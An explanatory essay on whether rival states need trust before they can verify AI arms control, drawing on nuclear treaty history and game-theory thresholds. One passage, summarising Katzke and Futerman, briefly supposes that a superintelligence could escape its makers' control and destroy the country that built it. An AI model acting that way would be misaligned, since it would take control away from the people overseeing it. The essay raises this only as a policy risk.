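# Trust Between Great Powers and the Verification of AI Arms Control

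## What verification is, and what trust means between rival states

Verification, in arms control, means judging whether another state is keeping an agreement. It now matters for artificial intelligence because governments are starting to consider limits on AI that make sense only if their rivals keep them too. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to declare in advance every AI training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a set size. Each government then receives a list from the other and has to decide whether to believe it. A run on the list might be bigger than stated or, worse, a run might be missing from the list.

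The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, describes a similar scheme. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before granting access. Inside one country this is a fairly ordinary kind of regulation. Between rivals, Washington would have to rely on Chinese companies to do the checking, and Beijing on American ones, so the scheme by itself would only move the problem of whom to believe from the developers to the computing companies. It remains unclear whether the two governments would need to trust each other before signing such a deal, whether good enough checking could replace trust, or whether trust and checking would have to build up together in small steps.

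### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification means using that information, along with other evidence, to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is the response to a judgment that it is not, from a quiet protest to retaliation or withdrawal.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, divides the verification process into five parts. The wording of the treaty defines compliance. Monitoring systems gather data, and analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence shows a violation and, if they think it does, seek a resolution. In the AI example, a satellite might photograph a large new building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Analysts might conclude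 that it is a data centre, probably full of AI chips, and find no declared training run that matches it. This would not establish a violation, because the building may only be running existing models for customers. Political leaders would have to decide what to make of the evidence, a step the report calls "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

Better sensors only partly solve the problem of verification. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes an unavoidable trade-off in which a more sensitive system catches more cheating but also raises more false alarms, which are innocent events that look like violations. Even when the facts are settled, people may disagree about what they mean.

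The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had no enforcer. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that each side judged the evidence for itself and took complaints to a joint commission, which could clarify facts and work out technical fixes but could not compel either side to act. The treaties depended on each side's ability to notice a serious violation early and respond to it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the general point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, yet each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. If they expect to play many more rounds, cooperation can last, provided that each can both see the other cheat and punish it afterwards.

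A state can do some monitoring without any help, using its own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, known as its national technical means. The first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles and missile defences, in 1972, relied on these means alone (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Treaties usually forbade each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, but the negotiators deliberately left the term vague. American participants told SIPRI that the Soviet Union would not openly accept US intelligence posts in third countries, while the United States would not accept a definition that excluded them.

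Cooperative verification, by contrast, needs the inspected state to take part, through declarations, inspections or installed devices. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, was the first treaty between the two countries to include intrusive on-site inspection. Harack and colleagues call the state showing that it complies the "prover" and the state or body checking it the "verifier". In a two-sided deal, each government plays both roles. A prover that keeps an agreement wants to be believed, because it loses a good deal if its rival wrongly concludes that it is cheating. It also wants to reveal as little else as possible. But a prover may also follow every procedure and still cheat wherever it expects to get away with it, and Harack and colleagues design their proposals with that kind of state in mind.

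Whether rivals need cooperative verification depends on what they can see from outside. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century did not include it because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification, hotline or observer visit, that makes a rival's conduct easier to read without limiting its weapons. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states and their North American partners gave notice of any manoeuvre in Europe with more than 25,000 troops. In September 2024 China warned what it called relevant countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The exchange of AI declarations in the opening example is a confidence-building measure if each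 government offers its list as a courtesy. Once either government relies on the other's list being complete, perhaps because it is holding back its own training runs in return, it needs verification.

### What there is to count in AI

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers produce those numbers by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, is the natural measure for a rule about training runs "above a set size". Using the finished model takes the same sort of chips, and both kinds of work happen mostly in data centres, which are large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest models then took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create. Anyone can copy data or code onto a drive and carry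 it away, but chips are easier to count than any other part of AI because they are physical objects and, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

Satellites and spies can give a rival a fair idea of how many data centres a country has and how much power they draw, but they cannot reliably show what the chips inside are computing. Checking a declared training run therefore requires the other country's cooperation. Harack and colleagues also make two deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers will be able to split one training run across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may soon get far more capability out of the same computing power. If so, monitoring only the largest data centres would miss a run spread over many small ones, and a size limit that seemed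 strict when the parties signed could be too loose a few years later.

Omissions from a declaration are harder to detect than false entries. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a declaration's correctness and its completeness. Until 1991, international inspections had in practice concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Mayhew and colleagues describe how governments gave inspectors more information and wider access after the discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because inspectors could count every chip in every declared data centre without showing that no undeclared one exists.

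The discussion so far concerns large-scale AI development. Limits on AI in weapons are harder to verify because they restrict the software inside devices such as drones and missiles, which are small and mobile, and which no military wants a rival to examine. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verifiability to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. They therefore favour agreements on the inputs to power, as one might control coal and steel instead of tanks. The drawback is that such an agreement leaves a military free to use any permitted model however it likes.

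### Four things a state can trust or distrust

When an official says there is not enough trust for a deal, the official could mean trust in at least four different things. People usually use "political trust" to mean only one of them, trust in the rival's intentions.

Political trust is one state's estimate of how likely a rival is to prefer keeping an agreement to breaking it. So trust comes in degrees, and the degree needed depends on the agreement.

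Trust in the instruments is separate from trust in the other state's intentions. An American inspector reading a power meter in a Chinese data centre may worry that the host has tampered with it, while the host may worry that the meter is also recording something else. Mayhew and colleagues address the two worries separately. Authentication gives the inspector reason to think that the data come from the measurement they are supposed to come from. An information barrier protects the host by measuring something secret and showing the inspector only a yes or no. With AI, the problem extends to the chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A Chinese engineer could therefore have good reason to suspect a monitoring feature in an American-designed chip, even if he trusted American intentions.

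Information that proves compliance can also expose military or commercial secrets, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, an up-to-date list of missile positions lets a rival check the number of missiles but also helps it target them. Governments have responded with managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits, such as keeping some equipment shrouded. Even so, a state that is confident its rival will keep the treaty might be just as sure that the rival's inspectors will collect whatever information they can.

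Finally, someone has to judge the evidence. Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow, each government did this for itself. US law, as published by GovInfo, calls for the Secretary of State to determine how far an arms control agreement can be verified. But even within one government, several people may need convincing. SIPRI asked whether the Soviet Union was demonstrating its compliance to the US President or to the US Senate, which might well want different amounts of proof. Other treaties give much of the job to an international organisation. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board finds building verification into the hardware particularly attractive where the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust. That would reduce the need for a trusted auditor, but the parties would have to rely more on the hardware.

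A government can have one of these kinds of trust without the others. It may have a very low opinion of its rival and still rely on a seal that its own engineers made. The kinds also affect one another, since a government that expects bad faith will examine the meter more closely. Engineers can improve a meter, and negotiators can change what inspectors are allowed to carry home, but neither group can do much directly about what the other side's leaders want.

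### Whether trust has to come first

Ronald Reagan's well-known phrase "trust, but verify" calls for both trust and verification but leaves open which depends on the other. Frank Rose, then a US Assistant Secretary of State, still gave the phrase as the goal of policy in The Diplomat in 2016. In the same article, he pointed out that New START, the 2010 US-Russian nuclear treaty, had 17 pages of text and more than 350 pages of annexes on monitoring, inspection and related measures.

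One view is that trust must come first, because a government that expects to be cheated will not sign an agreement, let alone admit inspectors. China has held a similar view. Its State Council Information Office wants nuclear transparency to be voluntary and to serve "strategic mutual trust", and in present conditions it gives most weight to openness about intentions and policies. In July 2024 China halted arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan, which its foreign ministry said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", as DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reported. Arms Control Today's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* reported that China would keep talking if Washington respected its "core interests" and created the "necessary conditions". China may have been using the talks as leverage as much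 as acting on a belief that trust must come first.

The historical evidence for this view is stronger. Podvig and Woolf write that most experts see the INF Treaty and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, as results of a thaw in US-Soviet relations, because relations changed before the two sides changed their approach to negotiating the treaties. But those treaties forced deep cuts. Some earlier agreements mostly committed the two militaries to what they would probably have done anyway, so a modest agreement may not need as large a thaw.

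The opposite view is that verification exists because trust is absent. Mayhew and colleagues make this argument in reply to governments that decline even to meet because trust is lacking: "Parties verify in the absence of trust." On this view, what matters is the stakes and the chance of detection. States agreed to ban chemical weapons only after they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades, whereas the treaty against biological weapons has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. But cooperative verification requires a government to agree to admit inspectors or install devices, and a government that sees the offer only as a trap will refuse.

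The remaining view is that trust and verification each make more of the other possible. A small agreement lets each side watch the other keep it. Each comes to trust the other more, and they can then accept more inspection and a larger agreement. Podvig and Woolf think that cooperative verification can help create trust, and Mayhew and colleagues think it can do so "eventually". Mayhew and colleagues also say that negotiations need "a baseline level of trust". This probably doesn't contradict their main claim, because believing that the other side's negotiators are bargaining seriously takes much less trust than believing that their government will keep its word for twenty years.

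If trust and verification grow together, they can presumably also shrink together. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* observed in the 1980s that a technical problem stays solved once it has been solved, while détente can become confrontation almost overnight. American and Russian inspectors still know how to count each other's missiles, but New START had expired by April 2026 with nothing to replace it.

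## How much trust an agreement needs, and how a rival earns it

In a 2025 interview, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both gain from a deal but neither can be sure that the other will keep it. How sure Vance would need to be that China would pause depends on how badly the United States would do if it paused alone and how much it would gain if China paused too.

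### The trust threshold

Suppose two states must each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or race. Game theorists label a state's four possible payoffs with letters. R is its payoff if both restrain, and P is its payoff if both race. T (for "temptation") is its payoff if it races while the rival restrains, and S (for "sucker") is its payoff if it restrains while the rival races. The numbers below only illustrate how far apart the four payoffs might be.

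| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | R = 10 | S = −3 |
| State races | T = 8 | P = 5 |

A state with these payoffs likes mutual restraint best and would race only if it expected its rival to race. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

Let p be the chance that the rival also prefers mutual restraint. This is political trust expressed as a number. Assume for the moment that a rival with this preference restrains and that any other rival races. On average, restraint then brings the state pR + (1 − p)S, while racing brings pT + (1 − p)P. To compare the two, write L for P − S, the loss from restraining when the rival races, and G for R − T, the gain from restraining when the rival restrains. Restraint is the better choice when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which means that p has to be above a threshold:

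p∗ = L / (L + G)

Here L is 8 and G is 2, so the threshold is 0.80. A government that is only 70 per cent sure of its rival does better on average by racing, even though it prefers the deal to any other outcome.

The threshold rises if leaders think an arms race does little harm, because P is then close to R, and so is T, which lies between them. With P at 9 and T at 9.5, for instance, a state would need to be 96 per cent sure. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) thinks today's great powers have shown little interest in arms control largely because their leaders do not see the lack of an agreement as harmful enough. On that view, trust and inspection methods come second, because both sides first have to want a deal.

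It is also optimistic to assume that a well-meaning rival will restrain itself. A rival that wants the deal might still race because it doubts the other side's intentions. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which two states with no hostile aims end up competing because neither can rule out that the other is hostile. So a government has to consider both what its rival wants and what its rival thinks of it.

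### What checking changes

Suppose a state has probability d of catching a racing rival in time to drop its own restraint and end up with P instead of S. The expected loss from misplaced trust falls from L to (1 − d)L, which lowers the threshold. If d is 0.5, the threshold is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If d is 0.9, it is 0.8/(0.8 + 2), or 0.29. With good enough checking, a state can sensibly keep a deal with a rival it thinks will probably cheat. If the rival can check too, the thresholds are even lower, because the state's own chance of racing unnoticed also falls.

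The same formula gives the amount of checking that each level of distrust requires. A state that sees a 50% chance that its rival prefers restraint needs a d of at least 0.75. If it puts that chance at only 10%, it needs 0.97, and if it is certain that the rival will cheat, only perfect checking is enough.

A violation is caught "in time" only if someone notices it, leaders accept the evidence, and their country restarts its own programme and catches up before the rival's head start does lasting damage. Otherwise the country gets something worse than P. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain that nuclear inspectors can plan for this by basing the frequency of their visits on a country's "breakout time", which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. AI has no equivalent, because nobody can predict well how much more capable a model will become with a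 given amount of extra computing. An inspectorate that is 90 per cent likely to find a secret training run within a year might therefore give a d of 0.9 or a d close to zero, depending on how far the rival gets in that year.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A state that stops complying whenever a sensor wrongly signals a violation will lose some agreements that the other side was keeping.

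### When cheating pays

All of this depends on a state preferring mutual restraint to racing ahead of its rival. Suppose instead that racing ahead is worth 14, with the other payoffs unchanged. Racing then brings 14 instead of 10 if the rival restrains, and 5 instead of −3 if the rival races. The game is now the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no level of trust makes restraint the better choice, since even a state certain that its rival will restrain does better by racing.

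Verification then has a different job, which is to deter. A cheat gets 14 if it escapes notice, and 5 if the other side catches it and resumes racing. Cheating stops paying when dP + (1 − d)T is no greater than R, that is, when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 4/9 = 0.44

A 44 per cent chance of detection is a fairly modest requirement, but it is enough only if a response follows. If a would-be cheat expects the other government to respond only half the time, perhaps because the evidence would be unclear or the allies unwilling, the required chance of detection doubles to 89 per cent. The response also has to take away most of what the cheat gained. If the cheat keeps enough of its head start to end up with 9 instead of 5, the required chance of detection is 80 per cent, and if it ends up with more than 10, deterrence fails even when detection is certain.

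Even here, each side needs some trust. It must believe that the other expects cheating to be detected and fears the response, though it no longer has to trust the other's good intentions. Suppose both sides can check and d is 0.5, just above what deterrence requires. Each side then gains so little by restraining, and risks so much, that it would have to be 89 per cent confident that the other had been deterred from cheating. If d were 0.9, it would need to be only 16 per cent confident.

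So verification can replace much of the trust in a rival's intentions, and must do so in the second game. It cannot make two governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and it is of little use to a government that would not or could not act on the findings.

Checking costs money and exposes secrets, so states have a reason to do less of it as trust grows. Powers (2025) models trust as a shortcut in which a player stops checking a partner who has cooperated often enough. When checking is expensive, this shortcut can do better than tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. But the shortcut would be risky for two states in the second game, because checking keeps each of them honest.

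### Is superintelligence a trust dilemma?

People disagree about which of the two games the United States and China are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is the first. They accept the assumptions of racing's advocates that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions imply that winning would be terrible. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat the world's militaries could also destroy the country that built it if its makers lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their country's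 democratic institutions.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. L is 1 and G is 8, so the threshold is one in nine, or about 0.11. They conclude that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. Its main role might be to establish some initial trust, which would then grow as each state watched the other keep the agreement. They are much less hopeful about arms control for AI in general, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

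The threshold is low because of the numbers assumed, and another example in the same paper produces a high one. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, an outcome it considers just as bad. It will build, because 10 is less than 20. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Whether the trust required is 11 per cent or 90 seems to depend mostly on how dangerous a country's leaders think it would be to win the race.

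A natural objection is that one country might pull ahead, keep its systems under control and turn its lead into lasting power. T would then be greater than R, as in the second game. Katzke and Futerman argue in a footnote that this is unlikely. If the lead grew gradually, the losing states would see it coming and could resort to espionage or force, and the benefits of gradual progress would probably spread across borders anyway. The reply is reasonable, but part of it relies on rivals being willing to start a serious confrontation over a data centre.

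In any case, an agreement depends on what leaders believe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the paper quotes, wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". A president who believes this and is not very worried about losing control is playing the second game, whether or not the belief is true. Vance's answer doesn't settle the matter either, since he did not say that the United States would pause if China did. Neither government can be sure how the other sees its payoffs, so a prudent agreement would be designed for the second game, with detection and a response strong enough to deter cheating. The same measures would also lower the threshold if the two governments were in fact playing the first game.

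### Signals that a cheat would not send

Better verification reduces how much a state needs to trust its rival, and the rival can also try to earn more trust. Announcing a preference for restraint does little to earn it, since a state that planned to cheat would announce the same thing.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd proposes that a trustworthy state can reassure its rival through costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to take. This works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. There is good reason to think they are, because both kinds of state lose if they hold back and the rival exploits them, but an untrustworthy state that holds back also gives up the chance to exploit its rival.

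Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model as a game with two rounds, a first deal followed by a main one. If the first deal is too small, an untrustworthy state will keep it in order to cheat on the main one. If it is too large, even a trustworthy state will not take the risk. In between, only trustworthy states cooperate, so cooperation is good evidence of what a state wants. With the payoffs Yoder and Haynes chose, states that see a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy need a first deal worth between two-thirds of the main one's value and twice its value. If they see only a one-in-ten chance, it must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the main one. Kydd is right that a suitable first deal always exists in the model, but the range gets very narrow when trust is low, and no government can measure the stakes of a treaty that precisely.

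Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played it for money in random pairs. The experimenters gave each player the payoffs of either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy type and told them the odds that their partner was trustworthy. Costly signals worked roughly as Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much as the second. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the stakes in the first were intermediate.

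However, starting trust mattered much more than the theory predicts. When players began with a one-in-three chance that their partner was trustworthy, pairs in which both players were trustworthy still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar a round, so heads of government might behave differently. But the students knew the exact odds and saw every move their partner made, and real governments have neither advantage. Leaders may also have motives that the experiment left out. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* points out that they sometimes encourage distrust of a foreign enemy to justify their own rule or their foreign policy, in which case they may not want to be convinced by the other side's signals.

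### Osgood's small steps

In 1962, long before Kydd's model, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to build trust, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a conciliatory step without waiting for a negotiation, and takes a bigger one if the other side responds. Osgood's rules, which the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted, include announcing each step in public beforehand, inviting the other side to reciprocate, and carrying on for a considerable time even if the other side does not. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed.

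Those two requirements conflict, because a step that is easy to reverse is also easy for a cheat to take. Osgood's answer was in effect persistence, since a long series of small sacrifices adds up to a large one that a cheat would be reluctant to make.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered an end to strategic bomber production, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests soon followed. It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but the Clinton St. Quarterly reports that his national security adviser had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The sacrifices were small. Both countries went on testing underground, and by the magazine's own account neither gave up anything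 that would have closed off future options.

### Gorbachev's unilateral steps

Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing was a harder trial of the method because the United States did not reciprocate. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) describes it in detail. The moratorium began on 6 August 1985, five months after Gorbachev took office, and he renewed it several times. The Soviet Union went about 19 months without a test, while the United States carried out more than 20. The moratorium ended after an American test in February 1987.

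The Reagan administration saw the moratorium largely as propaganda, with some reason. Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some American officials believed the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before this one began, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up. The United States was also modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Gorbachev told Reagan of his decision in a private letter only a day before announcing it publicly, which suggested to American officials that he did not expect agreement. In Kydd's terms, they thought a hostile Soviet Union could have made the same offer while giving up little.

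Keeping the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing in place for 19 months required a greater sacrifice, and this seems to have had some effect. American and Soviet experts on nuclear testing met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two testing treaties from the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill quote the scholar Alan Collins, who argues that Soviet persistence began to break down Western suspicion. They also quote Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, who found that it improved the Soviet image among the American public and US allies, but among only "a few" members of the administration.

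Later steps were harder to dismiss. *The End of the Cold War*, a book chapter on US-Soviet relations from 1985 to 1990, lists among them the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the December 1988 announcement of significant cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Europe. A Soviet leader who planned to threaten Western Europe would have lost a great deal by giving up those troops and tanks, and other governments could watch the units leave. But the two countries had already agreed on the INF Treaty by then, so it is difficult to say how much of the growing trust was due to the cuts.

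President George H. W. Bush announced unilateral nuclear cuts in September 1991, and Gorbachev answered with his own about a week later. Bush had briefed him beforehand, the cuts were large, and the two men already knew each other well. Bidgood and Revill cannot tell which of these factors mattered most, but they conclude that a fair amount of trust must already exist for a signal to succeed. This conclusion fits the experiment better than it fits Kydd's theory. Their evidence comes from only three cases, all American or Soviet.

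### Leaders who trust each other

Some scholars think the trust that matters is between individual leaders. Alecsandru (2020), in *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, sides with the view that trust has to come before inspection, because inspection makes each side vulnerable to the other. By her account, the United States mostly did the opposite during the Cold War, demanding more intrusive inspection when trust was lower.

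Alecsandru writes that Nicholas Wheeler and colleagues had already traced the verification of the INF Treaty to trust, emphasizing Gorbachev's sense of vulnerability and his perception that Reagan was trustworthy. Alecsandru, whose doctorate Wheeler co-supervised, thinks their account is too static and one-directional. In her account, both leaders create trust through how they behave in the negotiations, a process she calls the "diplomacy of trusting". She applies it to three US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, signed in 1979, 2002 and 2010.

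Meetings between leaders plausibly change their estimates of each other, and a leader may well learn things at a summit that satellites cannot show. But it is hard to tell cause from effect, since leaders who already want a deal have more reason to meet and to get on. Trust between two leaders also ends when one of them leaves office, and an AI agreement would probably have to outlast several presidents.

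### The reply from Soviet weakness

The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union made concessions because it could no longer afford to compete. There is evidence for this too. A Soviet official estimated in October 1991 that Gorbachev's answer to Bush would save about 11 billion roubles, and Bidgood and Revill think the savings may have helped win over reluctant advisers. In *Power, interests and trust* (1999), Forsberg replies that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust, which shifts in power alone do not explain. In *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), Jason Ralph accepts that GRIT played a part in how the military conflict ended, but adds that the Cold War was about more than the military balance.

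The two explanations are compatible up to a point. Economic trouble can explain why Moscow wanted to spend less on weapons, while trust helps explain why it thought it could do so safely and why Washington eventually believed the change was real. But weakness makes a signal less informative. If a bankrupt state would have made the same cuts whether it was hostile or friendly, a rival learns little from the cuts about what that state wants. The rival may still feel safer, but only until the economy recovers.

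### What would count as a costly signal in AI

A government gives up almost nothing by stating that AI should remain under human control, so the statement is weak evidence of its intentions. A unilateral pause in training large models looks more serious, but it shares the weaknesses of Gorbachev's moratorium. The government could reverse it almost at once, and if the pause came just after a major training run, critics abroad would say what Reagan said about Soviet tests. A pause is also harder to verify than a test moratorium, because an underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the border, while nobody outside a data centre can reliably see that its chips have stopped training a model.

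Leaving a very large data centre unused would be a better signal, since satellites could confirm that the site stayed empty. Any country would give up a lot by doing this, however, because the same building could have served hospitals and ordinary businesses. The signal would also mean little if the country lacked the chips to fill the site, just as Soviet poverty made Soviet cuts harder to interpret.

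A government could also open some of its data centres to foreign inspectors before its rival did the same. This would put real secrets at risk, but a state with a hidden programme elsewhere might still be willing to show visitors around its declared sites. Katzke and Futerman propose keeping the computers used to train the most advanced models separate from those that run AI for the military, so that inspection reveals less. A government could pay for this separation in advance. Because the separation would be useful mainly if inspectors eventually came, a government that never intended to admit them would have less reason to pay for it.

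Bidgood and Revill's practical advice applies fairly well to AI. They recommend telling the rival privately before going public, choosing steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and demonstrating afterwards that the promise has been kept. Their advice on timing is less encouraging. They find that unilateral steps have a better chance when both sides are at similar stages of military modernisation, especially when weapons development has levelled off. AI development has not levelled off in either country, and each government can still hope that the next advance will put it ahead.

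## Agreements made, kept and lost between distrustful states

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Governments that distrust each other can therefore sometimes reach arms control agreements. But people who say that trust has to come first may mean that governments need trust to sign an agreement, to let foreign inspectors in, or to preserve the agreement through a serious dispute. A case that counts against one of these claims may not count against the other two.

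### SALT I and what satellites could count

On 8 May 1972 President Richard Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet supply ships used. Eighteen days later, in Moscow, he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements known as SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites. The Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers for five years and capped the number on submarines.

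The negotiators limited launchers largely because satellites could count them. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes many months to build, and both agreements banned deliberate concealment. SALT I needed little trust partly because it did not limit warheads, which were important but hidden from satellites under the missiles' nose cones. Both countries went on to fit many of their missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew by thousands over the next decade.

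How hostile the two governments were in 1972 is also debatable. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) counts SALT I as a product of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the 1970s. Brezhnev's decision not to cancel the summit over Haiphong gives this view some support. SALT I is good evidence that rivals can strike a deal during a proxy war, but weaker evidence that they can do so when relations are bad in every respect.

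The ABM Treaty later survived a real violation. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. In the meantime the United States stayed in the treaty and, as Egel and Vaynman point out, the two countries concluded the INF Treaty with the dispute still open. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. One radar gave the Soviet Union little that it could use quickly, so the United States could wait. It might have been less patient with a more dangerous violation.

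### The Biological Weapons Convention

Six weeks before the Moscow summit, both countries had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It provided for no inspectors, and satellites were little help because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

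The United States needed very little trust to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, so the country gave up nothing new, and it could deter a biological attack with its thousands of nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. Around the time the convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet Union was expanding its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused Moscow of a violation but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. The full size of the programme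 became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet leaders probably cheated partly because they expected to get away with it. But Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme too. If their superiors assumed the same, the lack of inspection did damage in two ways. It hid the Soviet programme from Washington, and it left Washington with no good way to show that its own had ended.

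The convention is still in force, which shows that an agreement's survival is weak evidence that it works. Of these cases, it most closely resembles an AI agreement that consists only of promises, because software, like a laboratory, looks much the same from outside whatever its purpose.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran and the United States had been without diplomatic relations for 35 years when Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in July 2015. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, also included China, France, Germany, Russia and Britain. Iran accepted limits on enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors and, if taken much further, in bombs. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. President Barack Obama said the deal was "not built on trust" but "built on verification".

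The nuclear safeguards specialist Findlay counts at least 40 years in which Iran failed to meet its standard obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes. The 2015 nuclear deal therefore went well beyond ordinary inspection. Iran agreed to apply an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more sites so that they can look for undeclared material (Arms Control Association, 2022). It also accepted continuous surveillance at important sites and monitoring of its uranium from ore concentrate onwards. A secret bomb programme would then have needed a hidden supply of uranium as well as a hidden enrichment plant, because inspectors would have noticed any uranium missing from the declared supply.

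The negotiators also planned for cheating. Under a "snapback" procedure, a party that accused Iran of serious violations could bring back the UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Egel and Vaynman praise this design because it let the others punish Iran without leaving the deal, and let Iran win relief by returning to compliance. But the procedure applied only to Iran's violations. If the United States broke its commitments, Iran's main option was to stop keeping its own.

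In November 2017 the IAEA's director general was still reporting that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, according to a timeline by the United States Institute of Peace. By then President Donald Trump was already complaining of the deal's "many serious flaws", and in May 2018 he withdrew from it and brought back American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. From July 2019, the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding some of them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

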